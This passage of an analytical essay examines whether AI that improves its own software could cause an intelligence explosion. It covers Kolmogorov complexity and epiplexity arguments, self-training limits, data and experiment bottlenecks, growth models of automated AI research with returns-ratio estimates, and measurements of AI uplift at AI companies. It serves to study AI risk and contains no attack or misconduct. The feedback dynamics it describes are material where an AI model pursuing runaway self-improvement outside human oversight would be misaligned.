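Mahoney also proved that such a program gains almost no algorithmic information. The algorithmic information in a program, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose program 1 writes program 2, program 2 writes program 3, and so on. Anyone who has program 1 can reproduce program n by running the chain and stopping at step n. Program n therefore contains at most the information in program 1 plus the roughly log₂(n) bits needed to write down n. After a million rounds of improvement, the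 gain is at most about 20 bits. Yampolskiy (2015), in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, concludes from this proof that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

The proof is sound, but Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't follow, because algorithmic information ignores computation time. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page and determine every theorem that follows from them. They also determine the factors of 2^67 − 1, which the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced in 1903: 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays, though checking the multiplication takes only a few minutes. His result added almost no algorithmic information, but it gave people useful new knowledge.

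Peter de Blanc and Thomas McCabe showed in another 2008 exchange that algorithmic information is a poor guide to ability, since either can grow with little or no change in the other. De Blanc described a machine that copies itself and raises the model number on each copy. Eventually one of these machines builds a successor that is more complex than itself but no better at anything. McCabe pointed out that a billion computers have about the same complexity as one but can do far more work.

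Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that does, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. The argument holds only if the program has unlimited time. The forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that a machine may be able to simulate any successor it can build, but the successor itself could run much faster than the simulation.

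Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that does take limited computation into account. They imagine an observer with a fixed computing budget who looks for the shortest description of some data X:

total length = length of program P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The program describes the patterns that the observer can find, and the second term covers whatever the program doesn't predict. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that this observer can learn. The rest is noise to this observer, even if someone with a bigger computer could predict it.

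One experiment tested whether calculation can create learnable structure, using a row of 64 cells that were each on or off. A rule updated each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. A language model had to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row. Under rule 15, the patterns were so simple that the model learned them almost at once. Under rule 30, the results looked random and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the model kept improving as it trained for longer. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 created much for the model to learn.

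This answers Yampolskiy in principle, but it doesn't show how much a self-improving system would gain. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth with the size of the data. Their evidence for larger gains comes from experiments. They also warn that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

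However fast a machine is, it can't calculate some facts, such as whether a coin in a closed box shows heads. *From AGI to ASI* describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but only on science from before Newton. According to the report, the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. A good reasoner might still get some of the way. Newton's theory of gravity relied heavily on planetary observations that astronomers had made decades earlier, so the existing data supported much more knowledge than anyone had drawn from them.

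### Models that train themselves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far a language model can improve using only its own judgement. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. The model proposed several solutions to each puzzle, judged which were correct and trained on its own verdicts. They trained it on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

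Google's small model Gemma 3 4B initially got 31.0% of answers correct. The best versions reached 40.7% after one round of self-training, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, accuracy would never reach 45%. Starting with easier puzzles raised the best score only to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on true answers.

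The puzzles involve no facts about the world, so these results don't show that a model needs information from outside. The answers follow from the statements, and a short program could check them. The small model fell short because it judged its own work badly. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, did much better when it could revise its answers over several turns, reaching 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers. A model with one billion parameters hardly improved, going from 7.8% to 8.4%.

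*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which small models improve by solving problems that they generate from brief topic descriptions. According to the paper, the method "can only amplify existing knowledge". It checks whether a model's answers agree with one another, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness more widely. Models that correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes get worse, whereas reliable information about their errors can help.

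Repeated training on a model's own output can also destroy knowledge, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection mention a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 100 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 texts mentions the disease, in which case no later model will learn about it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets collapse as a loss of information from the training data and concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". That conclusion is too broad if it includes systems that get reliable feedback. A company can keep the original texts and discard generated answers that fail a check.

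Many reported successes come from systems that receive outside information, so they do not test a closed system. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-improvement as learning without continuous human supervision, which still allows teacher models, outside verifiers and data from the environment. For example, a model that learns from whether its programs run gets its feedback from a computer rather than from its own evaluation. The results of Qi and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the limits of a small model's judgement than about those of AI systems with tools.

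### Is prediction limited by data?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall argued that a machine could not become superintelligent simply by rewriting itself. In his view, that would require the machine to improve its predictions rapidly. He used a Bayesian model, in which an agent starts with some beliefs and revises them in light of data, to argue that self-modification alone can do little for prediction, because better software can't supply missing data. He therefore recommended that policy focus on data access and storage.

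For some problems, the amount of data limits how accurate a prediction can be. Someone estimating how often a biased coin lands heads will typically be off by about five percentage points after 100 tosses. Halving that error takes 400 tosses in total, and no algorithm can reduce that number without other information about the coin. For other problems, the data are sufficient but hard to use. An encrypted message may contain everything needed to identify the original text, yet nobody can decipher it in a reasonable time.

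Language seems to lie between these cases. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Children also have the advantages of sight, touch and a brain shaped by evolution, but a gap of more than 100,000-fold still suggests that better learning methods could extract much more from the same text. The Chinchilla formula, in which extra parameters can't make up for limited text, describes one training method, so it can't rule this out.

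Benthall also assumes that prediction matters most and that the machine improves by self-modification alone. Neither assumption fits current AI systems well. Designing a faster algorithm takes a great deal of search but may require no new facts. An AI system connected to the internet can also look up data, run programs or ask people questions. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine cut off from the outside world could learn everything, but it has little bearing on one that can collect its own data.

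### When the text runs out

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision was less pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved useful and models could learn from the same text several times. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

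The date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If a developer used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplied that number by 2.5 each year, it would reach 300 trillion in 3.3 years. A stock three times as large would last 1.2 years longer.

Developers have so far found other ways to improve their models. *From AGI to ASI* reports that later stages of training, often based on artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use at least as much computation as pretraining. A model can also use extra computation to find a better answer than usual, and its successor can learn to give that answer directly. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in roughly this way. According to the paper, data shortages are likely to slow progress rather than stop it. That seems reasonable for tasks where a computer can check the answers, but less certain for other tasks.

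In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such a system would act over months or years rather than in short conversations, and judge success by measurements such as a person's heart rate or an exam result, not by a human rater's opinion of its plan. Their example was AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

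There is no fixed limit on experience, but how fast it arrives depends on the environment. AlphaProof could learn quickly because a computer checked its proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that learning from physical experience, as in drug development, would be much slower, and suggested that this might naturally slow self-improvement.

### The pace of the physical world

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence is enough to solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he objected to predictions that superhuman AI would quickly cure ageing. He argued that no intelligence could work out how ageing happens just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because scientists haven't yet done the necessary experiments. Many of those experiments take years because researchers have to wait for cells and bodies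 to change.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted much of this but reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he listed five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, including experiments on cells and animals
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where theorists lack the measurements to choose between theories
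- intrinsic complexity, which makes chaotic systems unpredictable
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- physical laws

Amodei expected that intelligence would help researchers get around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He guessed that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Kelly and Amodei both think the world slows research down, but they disagree about whether a tenfold acceleration is still possible.

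Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how much of drug development AI has yet to speed up. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find the drug, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that a Phase 3 trial had begun on September 9. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the start of the project to a candidate molecule, which it chose in early 2021. Approval would therefore come ten or eleven years after the project began. If AI had designed the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

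Part of the remaining time is unavoidable. An earlier trial of rentosertib treated 71 patients for 12 weeks, but late-stage trials in this disease usually measure lung capacity over a year, and that year can't be shortened. The rest goes on recruiting patients, manufacturing the drug, analysing results and obtaining approval, and much of that could be faster. The first people received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2020 and American regulators authorised it nine months later, but that was in an emergency, with government money and tens of thousands of volunteers available.

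Kelly anticipated the reply that AI systems could simulate experiments instead of performing them. He argued that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that scientists have to check it against the real thing at the real thing's speed. DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and then predicted more than 200 million others. Past experiments can thus replace many future ones, but only for questions similar to those they answered. Nobody has comparable data on how whole human bodies respond to new drugs, for example.

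Companies could also run more trials at once. Each trial would still take as long, but a hundred simultaneous trials can produce a hundred results in the time one takes. Running trials in parallel helps less when each depends on the result of the one before, and simultaneous trials compete for patients and money.

Choosing better experiments may help most. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Stronger drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Jaffe and Sherburn found in *TasteVal* (2026) that AI systems already choose some computer experiments more efficiently than human experts, but nobody has yet shown a similar advantage in drug trials. Experiments on living bodies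 will still take months or years, so Amodei's tenfold acceleration would have to come mostly from running more and better experiments.

### Waiting in the equations

In Moravec's computers-only model, V is the speed of computers and V = exp(W). Each unit of knowledge takes a time of 1/V to produce, so faster computers can make this time as short as one likes. Now suppose that each unit also requires an experiment of fixed length w, and that researchers need its result before they can continue. Then

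dW/dt = 1/(1/V + w)

If W starts at 0, the solution is

t = 1 − exp(−W) + wW

V becomes infinite at t = 1 if there is no wait, but it stays finite at all times for any positive w, in line with Ord's theorem on generation times. Once thinking time has become negligible, W rises at a constant rate of 1/w and V grows exponentially. If w is 0.1, or about three and a half months in Moravec's units, V is 5.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 2, and knowledge eventually grows ten times as fast as it did with Moravec's unaided people. If w is 1, the growth rate at most doubles from its initial level.

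The same wait does much less to slow growth if researchers can start new experiments before the old ones finish, and if the number of experiments rises in proportion to computing power. Knowledge then arrives late but in ever larger amounts:

dW/dt = V(t − w)

Suppose w is 0.1 and V was constant at 1 before the start. At t = 1, V is 6.6, barely higher than in the previous case. At t = 1.5, V is about 160 if the experiments run one after another, but has more than 200 digits if they run in parallel. V still never becomes infinite. But the parallel case requires laboratories, materials and patients to multiply as fast as computing power. If only a fixed number of experiments can run at a time, growth becomes exponential again.

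Calculation could also bypass the wait altogether. Return to the one-at-a-time case with w = 0.1, and suppose that computers also produce knowledge by pure calculation at 1% of Moravec's original rate:

dW/dt = 1/(1/V + w) + 0.01V

V now becomes infinite at t = 1.67. The extra term is tiny at first, but it grows with V, while the contribution from experiments can't exceed 10. A physical delay therefore prevents a blow-up only if calculation eventually stops producing useful discoveries. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the small model had nearly stopped improving after three rounds. Research on AI software might keep producing gains for much longer, because its experiments run on computers and the results can improve the next AI system directly.

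## Models of AI improving its own software

Software research has fewer physical delays than most other ways of speeding up AI progress, because a company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns. Most models from 2025 and 2026 therefore hold hardware fixed to test whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. They take the idea production function from economics and replace the human researchers with AI systems.

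### From researchers to copies

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a unit of computation, and let C be the computation available for running AI researchers. If AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, the supply of research labour is

L = CA

When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the idea production function, as Ord does, gives

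dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, just as for a human population that grows in proportion to technology. Efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If λ and β are both 1, growth is exponential and the equation matches Kurzweil's basic model.

The ratio r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computer can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is 1.7 and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If it takes three times as many, r is 0.63 and progress slows.

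Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

The first doubling might be that quick because the automated workforce would be so large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computation to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would need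 no more computation than current ones and that OpenAI would use none to serve customers.

Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the same point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where they write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues suggest a second reading, in which A is the efficiency of training and a company uses gains in A to build more capable systems instead of running more copies. The equation then stays the same only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

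### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the software research. If software efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency quadrupled while effort doubled, r is 2.

Forethought relied most on evidence from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers and got a median r of 1.4. Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI. The table includes estimates for some other kinds of software, which are less relevant to language models.

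| Area | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Game-playing AI (data needed for training) | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |

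Paper counts leave out research that spills over from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision work that a count of language papers would not include. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and spending on computation instead of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. They gave computation a weight of two thirds, which is about its share of research spending. By this measure, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r is about 0.96. The estimate leaves out research done elsewhere, which also benefits OpenAI.

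Rapid growth in computing power may have inflated all the estimates for AI. Chan and colleagues point out that some improvements, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured software progress may come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with hardware fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. An r above 1 is plausible, but the evidence doesn't exclude values below 1.

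### A worked example

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three areas and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes r about 1.39, and p = 1 + 0.39 is also 1.39. They assume that software improvements currently double efficiency every 4.5 months. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at that rate, the solution is

A = (1 − t/16.65)^(−2.56)

where t is in months.

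| Month | A in the model | A if it kept doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.3 |
| 15 | about 375 | 10 |
| 16 | about 4,100 | 12 |
| 16.65 | infinite | 13 |

Li and colleagues get this blow-up at about 17 months when there is no deployment delay, and they present it as an illustration, not a forecast. The date depends on what "doubles every 4.5 months" means. In the table, it means the growth rate at the start, and because growth accelerates at once, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the blow-up comes at 19 months. Chan and colleagues use the second meaning. They also get 17 months, but as the time until progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

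A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas if researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would be less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the date of the blow-up depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r and the same initial growth rate, the blow-up comes after 23 months if λ is 1 and after nearly four years if λ is 0.5. The example's date could also be too late, because the calculation starts from the current pace and ignores the sudden increase in research labour when AI systems take over the research.

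### When more copies are not enough

The formula L = CA implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, so Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford applies here. Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks, some of which AI systems can do and the rest of which only people can do. In this model, AI improves in efficiency, which is how much a system gets done per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all.

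Good work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another, so the tasks that still need people limit how much efficiency alone can raise research output. In Tadepalli's baseline case, if AI labour is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks, research output is at most about six times what the same people could produce without AI. They can reach that limit because they all move to the remaining tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

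Improving capability alone is also not enough, for a different reason. If AI systems learn to do more tasks but don't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same computation over more work. Even an AI system that could do everything would then be equivalent to a fixed number of researchers, who couldn't sustain exponential growth if ideas keep getting harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires two things to happen each time cumulative research doubles:

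- the supply of AI labour more than doubles
- the most that research could produce with unlimited AI labour more than doubles

Tadepalli measures each by a returns ratio, and both ratios have to be above 1. The efficiency calculation resembles the earlier estimates of r but aims to measure the cost of running AI systems instead of training them. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

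Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from software and the rest from extra computation. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Combined with the limited substitution between tasks, this estimate gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

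That estimate may be too high. At the recent pace, and with extra computation included, it implies AI takes over about 92% of the remaining human-only work each year. METR's 96 software and research tasks are also unlikely to represent everything AI researchers do. But even half the estimate would put capability returns well above 1, so efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion.

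Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges of the inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of draws. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7% neither did. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence and the model leaves out several possible obstacles.

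Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. One study that Tadepalli uses retrained old model designs and found that improvements that work equally well at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. That figure alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. This is probably too low for a company that already has large computers, because it would benefit immediately from new methods that work only at scale. Still, published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so they can't establish whether the ratio is above or below 1.

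Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains rather than capability gains. In the baseline case, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But the data are so uncertain that a regulator couldn't tell whether a cut of that size had worked.

### Better judgement instead of more copies

Tadepalli's model treats an AI system that becomes better than any person at a task only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Taste is central to the AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In that model, AI first takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. AI systems then develop better taste, so the company learns more from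 each experiment.

A simplified equation shows what this changes. Let T be taste and E the number of experiments, which the hardware limits. If research effort is TE instead of CA, and taste rises as A^τ, then

dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1+λτ−β)

With E fixed, growth explodes if λτ is greater than β. Growth can then explode without more copies or more experiments, provided taste keeps improving fast enough as software advances. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of how efficiently AI systems choose experiments measure something close to T. Calculating τ from these tests would also require knowing how much A rose over the same period.

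### Loops through chips and the economy

Models that hold hardware fixed leave out some of the feedback, since AI can also help design chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

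Improvements in software and chips can together produce an explosion even if neither would alone. Suppose that AI labour is CA, as before, but that AI systems also improve chips, so that C grows by the same kind of equation as A, with the same λ. The combined loop explodes if the returns ratios for software and chips add up to more than 1. With ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, for example, growth would slow down in either loop alone but accelerate in the combined loop. An r slightly below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion over a longer period.

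In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result also depends on automation in the other sectors, so it is not evidence for an explosion through software alone.

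Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, not calculated results. The two chip loops have better odds than the software loop but are slower, because better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing to reach a data centre.

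### Experiments need computation

AI researchers can propose ideas faster than a company can test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computation that runs AI researchers from the computation used for experiments and training. The C in L = CA includes only the first. If experiments become the scarce input, millions of extra AI researchers may add little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make this precise with σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation for research. A σ above 1 means that either can largely replace the other, and a σ below 1 means that each needs the other. With hardware fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

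| σ | Growth explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative |

Here γ is the weight of computation in research. A negative β means ideas get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any automation.

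Even in the middle case, where Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two thirds, each estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also drop below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computation. But the most advanced models also grew, and researchers may need experiments nearly as large as those models to learn what works. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computation, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra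 researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company in every year, so the second estimate can't show what happens when that number changes. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computation.

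A σ of 0.89 would rule out an explosion in the long run but could still allow a very large speed-up first. The next table shows how much unlimited AI labour could increase research effort if computation for experiments stayed fixed and the two inputs started with equal weight.

| σ | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the maximum speed-up in software progress at about 30-fold when σ is 0.83. Progress would gradually slow below that level as new ideas became harder to find, but a bottleneck of this kind could still allow a decade of software progress in a year.

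One reply to the objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, however, this helps only if the predictions keep improving. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number doesn't keep growing over time.

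Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computation experiments need. This is true for experiments on models of a given ability. But a company can use the same algorithms to train a more capable model with all its computation, and a full-sized experiment on that model takes as much computation as before. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether experiments must use more capable models to remain useful as the most advanced models improve.

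History is some evidence against a very low σ. Computation per researcher has increased by orders of magnitude, and if the two inputs were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have held back progress by now. This argument is good if the input is raw computation but weaker if it is large experiments, because their size has increased too. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test, which is to randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve the software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes experiments as an input and holds the computation for them constant. This is more realistic than leaving experiments out, but the paper's answer still depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments.

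### Where the knowledge is

World knowledge appears in these models only as part of A, a single number that combines algorithms, training methods and ways of choosing data. A resembles Kurzweil's W in this respect, which covers only knowledge of how to build computers. Most of the models have no separate quantity for facts about the outside world or for the text from which AI systems learn those facts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is an exception because it treats data as a separate input to AI capabilities.

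The omission matters if better data caused much of the past progress that the models attribute to algorithms. Ho and Whitfill say evidence of this could lead them to consider a software explosion less likely. They add that AI systems might improve the data by filtering it, checking it or creating more varied problems. But these methods wouldn't supply facts that can only come from experiments on the outside world, so A could rise a thousandfold while knowledge of biology grew far more slowly.

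## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Leading AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can begin to measure the strength of this feedback loop instead of assuming it. They measure how much of the work AI does, how well it does that work, and how fast the resulting models improve.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote 80% of the company's code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% in September, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. For September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human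 workday.

None of these figures measures the rate of progress. If Claude took over 26% of the research and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the company would finish the same research about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be larger if Claude also helped with the work that people lead, and smaller if it mostly led minor projects that nobody would otherwise have done. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. That forecast is based on a few months of data, and Claude may have taken over the easiest tasks first.

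The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of research progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

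A simple formula for research output raises each input to the power of its weight. If coding has a weight of one third and the other work stays the same, an eightfold increase in coding only doubles researchers' output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Researchers also have to share the computers that run their experiments. If computation has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, doubling researchers' output makes progress only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as fast. By the same rule, adding 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's.

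In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found another bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

Asking staff how much faster they work is simpler but unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a reported fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thinks this is very unlikely. In a May 2026 review, METR also found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

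### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

A second trial, which started in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

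The true benefit was probably larger, because developers avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of them withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

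METR therefore tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot covers only one task and compares two AI models, so it shows how quickly AI assistance is improving but not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

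### Research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn tested research taste with eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model planned its own experiments, and the same coding agent ran every model's experiments. An attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the baseline.

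Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, reaching the same score with less than half the computation. The confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

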